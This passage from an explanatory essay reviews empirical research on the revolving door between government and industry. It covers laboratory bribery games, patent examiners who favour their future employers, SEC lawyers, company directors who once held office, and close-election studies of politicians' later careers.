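Tripling the gift made it less effective, perhaps because decision makers expected a producer to hand over something that was worth so much to them. This does not show that large favours, such as board seats, influence officials less than small ones, because even the large gift was worth less than a third of one round's wage. A larger gift was more effective in a field experiment by Armin Falk, described by Malmendier and Schmidt, in which a charity sent letters to about 10,000 potential donors. A small enclosed gift increased the frequency of donations by 17 per cent and a large one by 75 per cent.

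In another version, the client could offer the decision maker a share of the profits. Like the bonus for damaging reports in the theory of capture, this pays the decision maker to serve the person she represents. When clients offered a share, the gift did almost nothing to help clearly inferior products, although the data are too few to establish that the offer was the cause. In the 2012 version of the paper, clients offered a share only 30 per cent of the time. When they could have offered one and did not, gifts had a stronger effect than in the main experiment. An agency that introduced discretionary bonuses and then rarely paid them might therefore make its officials more receptive to companies.

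### How far the results apply to officials

The percentages do not show how many real officials repay favours. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums. In the original bribery game, they earned an average of about €17 for an hour and a half. An official may risk her career and pension, and she has a professional duty that the students did not have. These differences could make her more honest than the students. Other differences could make her more likely to return a favour, since a regulator often knows the company's staff personally and a job in the industry can be worth far more than any laboratory bribe.

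Neutral wording may matter less than one would expect. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2002) compared neutrally worded instructions with ones that openly described bribery and found no clear difference. They suggest that participants recognise the situation without being told.

The risk of punishment is a more important difference. In the bribery game, even a small chance of losing everything discouraged many pairs. A job offered after an official has left is usually legal, and if nobody made an explicit promise, there may be no offence to discover. An implicit exchange could therefore avoid one of the main deterrents in the experiment.

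In these games, the firm or producer also gives first and the official decides afterwards, so the results mainly concern her willingness to reciprocate. With a later board seat, the official acts first and the company has to reciprocate. The closest evidence on whether a company returns favours is that firms in the bribery game offered more after receiving one, but those payments could also buy the next favour. Both bribes and favours declined in the last few rounds, when there were few favours left to buy.

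A company that hires a departing official is in a similar position to a firm in the last round, because the official has no more decisions to make. The company may still reward her out of gratitude or, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, to impress her successors.

In Abbink's rotation experiment, a new official could not see how the firm had treated other officials, so the firm could not build a reputation for generosity. His result is consistent with the model, but the experiment did not test whether visible rewards can sustain the exchange. In a direct test, the official would decide first and then leave, the firm would choose whether to reward her, and the experimenter would vary whether the next official could see the reward.

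## Decision records: do officials favour their future employers?

To find out whether officials favour their future employers, researchers need a large number of similar decisions, the name of the official behind each one, and a record of where that official went next. The United States Patent and Trademark Office can supply most of this. It also assigns applications to examiners almost at random, so a company cannot easily steer its case to a friendly official.

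In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The 2024 revision covers applications from November 2001 to the end of 2015, 63 per cent of which ended in a patent. Examiners who later went to work on patents in the private sector handled 7 per cent of the applications.

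### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

An application goes first to the group of examiners who cover its narrow field of technology, and one of them receives it more or less by chance. The examiner then negotiates with the applicant's representatives over the claims, the sentences that define what the patent will stop other people from making or using. She usually rejects some claims at first, and the applicant narrows or drops them. Almost any application can succeed if the applicant narrows its claims enough, so when one fails, it is usually because the examiner insisted on claims so narrow that the applicant gave up. A supervisor must review each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp.

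The future employers are nearly all law firms. Even companies as large as General Electric send most of their patent applications through specialist firms, and the cover sheet on the patent office's letters names the examiner and the law firm but not the company behind the invention. The law firm wants the patent granted because success justifies its fees. It can also pay more than the government. After two years, an examiner typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000 at 2024 rates, including bonuses, while a patent attorney could start at up to $160,000. One firm, Finnegan Henderson, hired 48 examiners.

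Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which sets an examiner's treatment of her future employer against her treatment of other firms and allows for how successful each firm is in general. Its margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 14 points.

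A patent examiner seldom knows which firm will have a vacancy when she wants to leave, so if she is lenient to improve her job prospects, she can be expected to favour several firms she might join. Tabakovic and Wollmann could not observe which firms examiners hoped to join, so they used location, which surveys have found matters most to job seekers once they have chosen a type of work. After excluding all applications from firms that hired the examiner, they found that examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer.

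| Compared with other applicants | Firm that later hired the examiner | Other firms in its ZIP code | Other firms in its city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted (strictest comparison) | 8.5 points more | 5.0 points more | 2.3 points more |
| Later citations per patent | 21–27% fewer | 6–8% fewer | 6–11% fewer |

Citations are a rough measure of a patent's quality, since later patents tend to cite important inventions more often. If an examiner applies a lower standard to certain firms, some weak applications are approved and those firms' average citations per patent fall. The shortfall is large for the future employer, but for its ZIP code it is small enough to be chance.

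Future employers also got broader patents. Examination usually adds about 65 words to an application's shortest independent claim, mostly qualifications that narrow it. When the law firm later hired the examiner, examination added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. Tabakovic and Wollmann put less weight on this result because the claims data contained errors they could not correct.

### Innocent explanations for the pattern

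The evidence counts against some innocent explanations. Examiners did not choose their cases, so they could not have seemed generous by picking strong applications from favoured firms. The result also hardly changes when the comparison includes only firms that hired at least one examiner, so it is probably not explained by big patent practices attracting both good inventions and former examiners.

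Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A law firm might happen to send an examiner several excellent applications, which she grants on their merits. She might then form a high opinion of the firm and later apply for a job there, in which case the grants would have led to the job without any favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann think this unlikely, since the firms are well known and an examiner would learn little about them from a few files. The leniency towards neighbouring firms also counts against it. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they call this somewhat stronger evidence than the main result, because a liking for one particular firm cannot explain it.

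Examiners favoured their future employers by an average of 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Private firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009, so examiners had more to gain in good years from staying on good terms with a possible employer. Their honest opinion of a firm should not depend on the state of the economy. The comparison rests on only about fifteen yearly estimates, although a similar pattern appears for firms in the same city.

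A further test used the places where examiners had studied. Examiners who left the agency tended to find work near their old university, so someone who studied in Minneapolis was more likely than others to join a Minneapolis firm. An examiner's decisions at the patent office could not have affected where she had studied, so they cannot have caused this link. Examiners who later left for private practice granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Those who stayed at the agency until the end of the study did not, which suggests that local loyalty was not the reason.

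That last comparison has a weakness. People who move back to the region where they studied may feel more attached to it than people who stay in Washington, and that attachment could explain both the generosity and the move. But it would not explain why the favour doubled when firms were hiring. Together, the tests are strong evidence that hopes of a job influenced some decisions.

The decision records don't show that anybody made a deal. Examiners gave firms near their future employer more than half as much leniency as the employer itself, and firms that never hired them can hardly have promised them jobs in return for patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an explicit bargain, a tacit understanding and a social norm would all look the same in the data. In their view, an examiner may merely want to avoid annoying somebody she is about to ask for an important favour.

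The study also can't show whether lenient examiners got better jobs than strict ones, because the public rosters of patent practitioners list employers but not salaries. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that leniency is the main thing law firms look for. They decline to recommend a ban on later jobs, since a ban could deter good candidates and reduce examiners' effort.

### Officials who found jobs after being strict

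At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, officials who left for private practice were, if anything, tougher than those who stayed. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

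The SEC settled 93 per cent of the cases, so whether it won or settled is a poor measure of toughness. The researchers instead recorded the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from them on the other two measures.

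The contrast was sharper for lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. An increase in the future employer's specialisation from the middle of the range to the top quarter was associated with 28 per cent higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely. These results fit Che's model, in which officials enforce strictly to show their skill. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington or went to firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

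An SEC lawyer could do a company a much bigger favour by dropping the matter before it reached court, but such cases could not be observed in the study because the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates without charging. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before an investigation reached litigation. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* reports that the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to have helped stave off enforcement or other oversight, including cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

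deHaan and colleagues tried to get at this indirectly. When a scandal is all over the news, SEC lawyers have little choice about bringing a case, so a lawyer who wanted to be lenient would have to do it through the charges. The researchers found no sign of softer charges in these cases. That is mildly reassuring, but a quiet case that nobody ever filed would still be missing from their data.

The evidence on bank supervisors is more indirect. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. It compares job moves in each state and year with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas the paper reasons that fewer would leave at such times if banks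 rewarded leniency. It also cites research by Agarwal and others, who found that more state regulators moved to the private sector where they had given banks harsher ratings.

Lucca and colleagues suggest that supervisors learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge. They call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". The test does not link a supervisor's own decisions to the bank that later hired her. Banks in trouble with their regulators need people who understand the rules, so departures could rise with enforcement even if the best jobs went to the most lenient supervisors.

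Agency heads who move between the private sector and government also appear strict. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), an earlier version of the study by Duchin and colleagues, covers the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. Duchin and Wang classed heads as revolving-door regulators if they had worked in the private sector for more than six months in a row both before and after leading the agency. Under these heads, agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year and collected 486 per cent more in fines than under other heads.

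The figure for fines is hard to take literally. Duchin and Wang translate it into an extra $831 million per agency each year, but they report that the average agency collected only $171 million. Nearly half the heads in a typical year belonged to the revolving-door group, so an extra $831 million for each of them would by itself put the average near $400 million. The increase in the number of actions is more believable, but Duchin and Wang credit each penalty to whoever led the agency on the day it was imposed, even if a predecessor began the case. Some agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also had only revolving-door heads throughout the period, so those heads can't be compared with others at the same agency.

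### A strict official can still favour one company

An agency's totals do not show how it treated any single company. Suppose Hale supervises ten companies that each paid the same amount in fines under her predecessor. She raises the fines of nine by 20 per cent and halves the satellite company's. Total fines rise by 13 per cent, so a researcher who saw only the total would conclude that Hale was tough and miss the favour to the satellite company.

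Something similar happens at credit-rating agencies, the private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes research by Elisabeth Kempf on 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Investment banks were on average more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones. But an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job at that bank.

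Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia likewise found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Tabakovic and Wollmann call modest. Rating agencies lose business if investors stop trusting them. Government offices don't face that risk, so public officials may have more room to be generous, though nobody has compared the two groups directly.

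The patent data contain the same combination of ability and favour. Overall, patents granted by examiners who later left for private practice drew 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Only their decisions about future and possible employers were worse. A law firm can thus hire an examiner because she is good at her job, even though she has also favoured the firm. Proving either the quid pro quo or the knowledge hypothesis therefore does not disprove the other.

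Research on FCC commissioners is an early example of the same difficulty. Emery and Faccio list Cohen's 1986 study among those finding that lenient regulators were less likely to move to the industry afterwards. Lucca and colleagues highlight another of Cohen's findings, that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns which commissioners got industry jobs and the second concerns how their votes changed as they prepared to leave. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts this late shift, but an honest change of views could also produce it.

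An official's incentives also depend heavily on who does the hiring. A patent law firm needs the examiner to approve its own applications. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains clients when enforcement is strict. It has little reason to reward a government lawyer for going easy on another firm's client, and good reason to hire the lawyer who was hardest to beat. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another. They did not establish whether a lawyer was gentler than usual when her own future employer represented the other side, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for examiners.

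More people also watch the trial lawyer's work than the examiner's. When the SEC charges a chief executive, the financial press reports it and every defence firm can see who handled the case. When an examiner rejects one application among hundreds, the only people likely to notice are the law firm that lost and its client. A trial lawyer can therefore show her skill by being tough, but an examiner gains very little from it. Leniency is also safer for the examiner, because her supervisor rarely looks closely. Favours should therefore be more common in routine approvals than in public litigation.

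This is a tendency at most, and the evidence on enforcement is mixed. Duchin and Wang cite one study in which SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions once they faced stricter limits on later jobs, and another in which insurance commissioners who later moved to the private sector had been more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes the revolving door as "not a single, undifferentiated practice". An average across all agencies would hide the difference between offices where officials grant favours and offices where they are more diligent.

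### Loyalty to a former employer

Officials may also favour their former employers. Studies of the FCC again conflict. According to Emery and Faccio, Gormley reported in 1979 that the arrival of commissioners from broadcasting made decisions in the industry's favour more likely, while Cohen later found that an industry background did little to explain how commissioners voted. For a smaller set of SEC lawyers with records of their earlier careers, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between those who had come from private law firms and the rest.

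The evidence is clearer for the accountants who check companies' financial statements for the SEC. Most of them used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most American listed companies. An SEC accountant who came from Deloitte may therefore review the accounts of a company that Deloitte audits. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom-of-information requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants, and examined over 19,000 reviews.

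It is usually hard to know whether a reviewer missed something or there was nothing to find. The researchers therefore studied financial statements that the companies later had to correct, so each one certainly contained an error. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, an account of the study from their business school, the McCombs School of Business, reports that teams with no connection to the auditor caught the error 32 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 19 per cent for teams that included one of the auditor's former employees. In their 2024 summary, Kubic and colleagues had put the difference at about 30 per cent, so its exact size is uncertain.

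The connected teams asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they asked about the right part, they pushed back less against the company's replies, and the company was less likely to correct it. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. The agency seems to avoid such pairings at first. A new reviewer had a 3 per cent chance of being assigned a company audited by her former employer, but by the second year the chance was 25 per cent.

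Toynbee suspects that the reviewers are unaware of the bias. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a McCombs School of Business article on the research, notes that the bias appears even when the regulator has no personal stake and no continuing relationship with the company or its auditor. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak describes.

Reviewers' hopes of returning to their old firms may still explain part of the effect. Reviewers who want to go back probably leave the SEC sooner, so those still there after five years are likely to be the least interested in returning. The effect would then fade with time even if loyalty played no part. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether reviewers who later returned to their old firms had been the most lenient towards those firms' clients.

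### Ministers and agency heads

None of these methods works well for a minister. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 500 comparable decisions in each group to detect a difference of 8.5 percentage points around an approval rate of 65 per cent. Tabakovic and Wollmann's data include nearly 300 applications for every working day. Hale might decide twenty major licences in her whole time in office, and one or two of them would involve the company that later hired her.

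Those few decisions would also be hard to compare. A case reaches a minister because it is unusually important or because officials disagree about it, and no colleague is deciding a similar case at the same time. If a minister approves a merger and later joins the merged company's board, nobody can observe what another minister would have decided. With patents, random assignment to examiners lets researchers estimate this reasonably well.

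Senior officials can also help a company without making a decision about it. They choose which rules to write, which problems the agency will investigate and whom to promote. A minister who never proposes a costly safety rule leaves no application or case file for a researcher to count. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call capture of the SEC through its leadership an "unexplored risk" and judge the research on its ordinary staff inconclusive. deHaan and colleagues state that their results do not cover the SEC's senior leaders.

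Duchin and Wang studied agency leaders, but they measured the yearly output of whole agencies. Thousands of employees contribute to that output, and an agency would have imposed some of the fines under any head. A single favour worth a billion dollars to one company could go unnoticed in these totals, particularly if the agency was fining many other companies.

The patent results should not be applied directly to ministers either. An examiner is usually a junior employee with a few years' service who moves to an ordinary full-time job, as many colleagues have done. A former minister may receive a board seat that pays well for part-time work, which could be a stronger temptation. But journalists and political opponents watch ministers much more closely than anyone watches examiners, and a minister who is already rich or close to retirement may not care about another job. Ministers could favour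 future employers more or less than examiners did, and we cannot tell which from decision records.

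## Career records: which officials become company directors

The later careers of ministers and other senior officials are easier to study than their decisions. Listed companies publish the names and backgrounds of their directors, so researchers can count how many once held public office and estimate how much the office helped.

### Former officials at the largest American companies

For *Leave the Door Open?* (2026), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo read the filings of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. Of the 6,430 directors and senior executives in 2023, 495 (7.7 per cent) had worked in government, and 298 of the 500 companies had at least one of them. Emery and Faccio made a wider count covering 2000 to 2018 and found former officials of executive agencies among the senior executives of more than half the companies.

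About 89 per cent of the 495 former officials were directors, but so were roughly 84 per cent of everybody in the sample, because the average board had 10.8 members. Companies therefore do not necessarily prefer former officials for their boards. Almost 5 per cent of the former officials were chief legal officers and 2 per cent were chief compliance officers, jobs in which knowledge of the rules is plainly useful.

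The largest group, 83 people, came from the armed forces. The table covers some of the other public employers.

| Last public employer | Former officials in the S&P 500 | Share who had held senior posts | Average years between that post and the current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 65 | 28% | 3.7 |
| Department of Defense | 30 | 63% | 6.6 |
| Department of Justice | 17 | 59% | 13.5 |
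| Department of Energy | 15 | 93% | 11.7 |
| Congress | 14 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 | 69% | 11.4 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4 | 75% | 6.0 |

The Federal Reserve's total of 65 is misleading because many of these people had sat on the boards of its regional banks. Business executives often hold those part-time posts alongside their main jobs, so they may never have left the private sector.

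Eckstein and colleagues write that 60 per cent of the former officials had held senior posts, which in a federal department means the top three levels. But their figures for each agency add up to 198 out of 495, or 40 per cent, partly because they classed nobody from the armed forces as senior.

They count 184 direct transitions, meaning moves into a company's top ranks within two years of leaving office. That is 37.2 per cent of the 495, although one of their charts gives 41.9 per cent. The chart would give the higher figure if it left out about 56 people with missing dates. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers measured the time until each person's current job. Someone who joined one company immediately and moved to another five years later would count as having waited five years.

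Only 128 of the former officials, or 26 per cent, worked in the sector they had dealt with in government. This does not show that most of these hires have little to do with regulatory favours, because politicians, government lawyers and SEC staff could not count as staying in the same sector, however much their decisions had affected the company. For example, a former senator who had voted on drug prices and then joined a drug company would not be among the 128. Without those groups, the share rises to about 31 per cent.

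### Senators, governors and the choice between boards and lobbying

Former officials are a small minority of company directors, but politicians who leave high office often become directors. Palmer and Schneer (2016) found in *Capitol Gains* that almost half of former American senators and governors later sat on the board of at least one listed company. In an article for Good Authority, a political science publication, they reported that more than 45 per cent of senators who had left since 1992 had joined a board, while only 20 per cent had registered as lobbyists. Board seats paid an average of $251,000 a year.

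These figures are compatible with the small number of former members of Congress on S&P 500 boards, because few senators leave at once (sixteen left during or at the end of the 2013–14 Congress) and Palmer and Schneer counted seats at all listed companies. Former members of the House join boards much less often. The Fiscal Times' *These Ex-Congress Members Are Making Big Bucks on Corporate Boards* puts the share who do at 11 per cent.

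Of the senators and governors who took a board seat, 60 per cent did so in the year they left office. Mike Johanns left the Senate on 3 January 2015 and joined the board of the farm machinery maker Deere five days later. He had sat on the Senate's agriculture committee, but he had also been secretary of agriculture, so Deere had an obvious reason to want him even if he had done it no favours.

Former senators must wait two years before lobbying but can join a board at once. *Postpolitical Careers* (Palmer and Schneer, 2019) compared the two routes for a wider group that included cabinet members, ambassadors and other executive branch officials. Apart from House members, former officials were more likely to join boards than to register as lobbyists. They also joined boards sooner and faced fewer ethics rules there.

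Stricter lobbying rules appear to push former officials towards jobs such as board seats. If so, a fall in the number of registered lobbyists after a reform would be poor evidence that companies were hiring fewer former officials.

### What winning an election is worth

Some former senators would have joined boards even if they had never won an election. Many were already successful in law or business, and the qualities that attract voters may also attract companies. The ideal test of whether holding office makes a difference would assign Senate seats by lottery, and very close elections come near to this. A candidate who wins by a few hundred votes probably resembles one who loses by a few hundred, and bad weather could have reversed the result. If the winners are more likely to join boards afterwards, holding office is probably the reason.

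Near-ties are too few to compare on their own, so researchers also use races that were less close. They plot what later happened to each candidate against the margin of victory or defeat, and fit one line to the losers and another to the winners. They then measure the gap between the lines where the margin is zero. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Palmer and Schneer also had to allow for candidates who lost once and won later. Suppose that 40 per cent of narrow winners join boards, compared with 25 per cent of narrow losers, but that a quarter of the losers later win office. Winning the first race then raises the chance of ever holding office from 25 to 100 per cent, or by 75 percentage points. Dividing the 15-point gap in board membership by 0.75 gives an effect of 20 points for holding office.

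They estimate that winning a Senate seat or governorship raises the probability of later board service "by roughly 30%". It is unclear whether they mean a relative increase or percentage points. If 30 per cent of losers joined boards, 39 per cent of winners would do so on the first reading and 60 per cent on the second. In their article for Good Authority, they describe a 30 per cent increase in the odds, which does not settle the question.

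Palmer and Schneer also estimate that holding office raised politicians' income from board service by more than $125,000 a year. At the average pay of $251,000, a 30-percentage-point increase in board membership would add only about $75,000 per candidate, and a relative increase of 30 per cent would add much less. The income estimate is therefore closer to what a percentage-point increase would produce, and politicians with several board seats might account for the difference.

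Serving in Congress also raises the revenue of those who become lobbyists. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* (Ban, Palmer and Schneer 2019) compared lobbyists who had narrowly won or lost congressional elections and found that the former members brought in more.

All these estimates measure the value of having held office, whether or not the politician granted any favours. One senator might secure a tax break for a company, while another opposes it but understands tax law and knows everybody on the finance committee. If both later join boards and their defeated opponents do not, both add equally to the estimate. To look for favours, a researcher would have to link senators' votes to the companies that later hired them, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent decisions. This would be difficult because most Senate votes affect many companies at once.

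The method also does not work for appointed officials such as Hale. Nobody publishes a ranking of the candidates for her post, so researchers cannot compare her later career with the runner-up's.

### Which senators companies choose

If companies mainly wanted expertise, they would prefer senators who had worked on relevant subjects, whereas if they wanted access, they would prefer those with many friends still in Congress. In their Good Authority article, Palmer and Schneer report that most committee memberships made no difference to a senator's chance of joining a board, except for the finance and intelligence committees. Party leaders and committee chairs were no more likely to join boards than other senators. Connections mattered more, and senators who had built links with colleagues by co-sponsoring bills were more likely to become directors. The abstract of the published paper emphasizes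 committee service more, particularly in finance and military matters, which can give a senator both skills and connections.

Marginal Revolution's *Is the revolving door a moderating force on politicians?* (2021), however, quotes a paper by Benjamin Egerod and Hai Tran, who found no evidence that seats on powerful committees, networks or a strong legislative record helped former legislators onto boards. They found that companies strongly preferred moderates. When more legislators were willing to become directors, companies became less likely to choose those with extreme views.

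Palmer and Schneer found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives, but both results can be true, since companies could avoid extremists of both parties equally. Egerod and Tran conclude that radical behaviour hurts politicians because it closes off one of the best-paid careers after politics. A politician who wanted a board seat would then have a reason to be moderate in general, without doing anything for a particular company. However, their result concerns which politicians companies choose, and politicians may not have changed their behaviour in response.

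### The estates of British politicians

Eggers and Hainmueller (2009), in *MPs for Sale?*, used close elections to find out whether serving in the House of Commons made British politicians richer. Former members of Parliament (MPs) do not have to disclose their incomes, so the researchers measured wealth at death, using the estates of 427 Conservative and Labour candidates who had stood between 1950 and 1970. Of these, 165 had won a seat and 262 had lost, all by fewer than 10,000 votes.

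Conservative candidates who narrowly won left estates worth about £546,000 at 2007 prices, compared with about £298,000 for those who narrowly lost. The winners' estates were 83 per cent larger, with a margin of error from 8 to 212 per cent. For Labour candidates, winning made no clear difference.

Several checks support the Conservative result. The jump in wealth was larger and clearer between narrow defeat and narrow victory than at other vote margins, and winners did not live longer than losers. Parliamentary salaries are unlikely to explain the difference in wealth, since more than three-quarters of the new MPs in a 1979 survey had taken a pay cut.

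Outside jobs are a better explanation. In 1983, the Conservative candidates who had won seats in Parliament held an average of 0.46 directorships at listed companies, compared with 0.13 for those who had lost, after adjusting for age, education and other differences. If office had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Eggers and Hainmueller estimate that, when private companies are included, an MP gained roughly one extra directorship, worth about £25,000 a year.

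They then checked whether directorships could explain the larger estates. Research on American estates suggested that people leave about a quarter of their extra earnings to their heirs, so an extra £250,000 at death implies about £1 million in extra lifetime earnings. The typical Conservative MP served for 18 years and lived for another 17. Over those 35 years, £1 million is about £29,000 a year, close to the value of one directorship. The calculation is rough, but it shows that directorships could account for much of the gain.

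British MPs earned some of this money while still in Parliament, where they could sit on company boards unless they were ministers. About half of Conservative MPs did so in each of the three years studied (1975, 1990 and 2007). The estates combine that income with whatever MPs earned after leaving. A company that pays a serving MP can also ask for help directly, without relying on the implicit exchange that De Chiara and Schwarz describe.

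Eggers and Hainmueller think companies were paying for political knowledge and connections. In one of their examples, Reginald Maudling joined a merchant bank a month after he stopped being Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1964, while still an MP. His fees were an estimated five or more times his parliamentary salary. According to the journalist Andrew Roth, the bank told financial reporters how useful a former minister's knowledge and contacts were. This fits Eggers and Hainmueller's explanation, and it does not indicate that Maudling had done the bank any favour as Chancellor.

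The contrast between the parties shows that politicians' wealth can be a misleading measure of influence, because an interest group that controls a party does not need to enrich its politicians. Between 1945 and 1975, trade unions sponsored more than 40 per cent of Labour MPs, and they provided most of the party's money. An MP who went against his or her union could lose the sponsorship and then the seat. Businesses had no comparable hold over the Conservative Party, so they competed to hire individual MPs. Eggers and Hainmueller consider this the main reason only Conservatives grew richer, although Labour members may also have disapproved of company boards.

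### Swiss legislators who were already directors

A simple count of politicians on boards can be misleading. *Do Firms Hire Politicians as Directors?* (Luechinger, Schelker and Schmid, 2025) reports that 51.6 per cent of members of the Swiss lower house held a directorship, compared with 3.2 per cent of the general population. However, Switzerland has a part-time parliament and allows its members to sit on boards.

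One study followed 25,509 candidates in Swiss elections from 1931 to 2015. Elected candidates were 32.8 percentage points more likely to be directors than unsuccessful ones. Among candidates who narrowly won or lost, however, winning raised the probability by only 3.6 to 7.4 points, and most of these estimates could be due to chance. The study found no effect for large companies. Most of the politicians on boards would evidently have become directors even if they had lost.

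This result mainly concerns serving politicians, so it does not contradict the American findings about those who have left office. Luechinger and colleagues accept that companies in Britain and the United States hire former politicians as effective lobbyists. In the research they review on politicians' finances in other countries, politicians in recent periods and under strong institutions seem to gain from office mainly through generous official pay, if they gain at all.

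### Whether better jobs draw politicians out of office

The prospect of a later job can affect the public even if no politician grants a favour to get one, because it may change who stays in office. Egerod (2022) studied this in the United States Senate in *The Lure of the Private Sector*. Researchers cannot see the job offers that senators turn down, so Egerod estimated each senator's prospects from the success of similar former senators who had become lobbyists. He grouped senators by their careers before politics and, separately, by their committees, then calculated the average size of the lobbying contracts that former senators in each group worked on.

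If contracts for former senators with a legal background became larger, for example, serving senators with that background could expect better offers. They did not control the size of those contracts, so a rise in departures would suggest that they were leaving because of the better prospects.

Egerod's data cover 205 senators who served between 1997 and 2015. Of these, 56 left for jobs in a broad category that included companies, lobbying firms, think tanks and universities. When the average contract grew by about $91,000, the probability that a senator would leave for such a job rose by 3.7 percentage points. This is a large effect, since the average probability in any two-year Congress was 4.7 per cent. When he grouped senators by committee, the increase was 2.5 points.

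A senator's pension terms improve after certain lengths of service, which gives those close to the next improvement a reason to stay. Better lobbying prospects had the largest effect on senators with no further improvement to wait for, and no discernible effect on those whose terms would improve before the next election. The prospects also had no effect on whether senators retired from work altogether, as one would expect if the lobbying jobs were the attraction.

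The estimate is less certain when Egerod tries to isolate what each lobbyist personally earns. With this measure, the effect falls to 2.3 points in the simplest comparison of senators with similar earlier careers, and could be due to chance. He suggests that senators, who are generally wealthy, may care about interesting work as well as money.

Specialists responded most strongly. The same improvement in prospects raised the probability of leaving by almost 7 percentage points among senators who had sponsored about 20 bills per Congress, and by about 3 points among those who had sponsored 40. Senators who concentrated on a narrow range of subjects also seemed more likely to leave. If the Senate loses the members who know most about a subject, the rest may depend more on companies for information. In the House, preliminary results suggest that the least wealthy members respond most strongly.

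Egerod measured departures, not how senators treated future employers while in office. Research by Michael Shepherd and Hye Young You, which Eckstein and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring conduct. Members of Congress who employed an aide who later went through the revolving door sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce. The aides may have worked harder to impress future employers, as Che's model predicts, or ambitious aides may have chosen busier offices. We also can't tell from the number of bills whether the legislation helped the companies that later hired the aides.

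## What companies gain from people in office and former officials

A company can benefit from public office by hiring a former official or by having one of its own people in office. According to *Politics for Profit* (Szakonyi, 2020), roughly a third of the world's members of parliament come from the private sector. Researchers have studied how politicians' companies fare after an election and how other companies fare after hiring a former official. In both cases, a gain may come from favours or from skill and contacts. A rise in the share price may also reflect only what investors expect.

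### American executives who win elections

For *Executives in Politics*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang read the official biographies of all 2,045 people who won federal office in the United States between 1980 and 2018. They classed 390 as business politicians, meaning people who had founded, owned or led a company outside farming before they won. Business politicians held 13.3 per cent of federal elected offices in 1980 and 22.6 per cent in 2018. The definition includes owners of small local firms, so the increase does not necessarily mean that large corporations have more of their people in Congress.

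Executives seem to have become keener to run for federal office, but voters are no more willing to elect them. Among executives who ran, the share who won fell from 77 per cent in the years up to 2000 to about 50 per cent afterwards. An executive who ran received an average of $53,000 from the company's staff and political fund, compared with $9,000 for the company's favourite candidate in other years. The company may expect something in return, but its employees may also give out of loyalty to somebody they know.

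To estimate what a victory was worth to the company, the researchers used an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its usual behaviour when news arrives. It has three steps:

1. Choose a short window around the event, for example from the day before an election to three days after it.
2. Use an earlier period, here about a year of trading, to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the stock market.
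3. Subtract the return this pattern predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.

Suppose the satellite company's chief executive wins a Senate seat. The company's shares normally rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. Around the election the market rises by 1 per cent and the shares rise by 2.6 per cent, so the abnormal return is 1.4 per cent.

That was also the average in the 80 real victories the researchers studied, and it was worth about $200 million to an average company in the sample. Estimates over windows of other lengths ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, with weaker statistical support.

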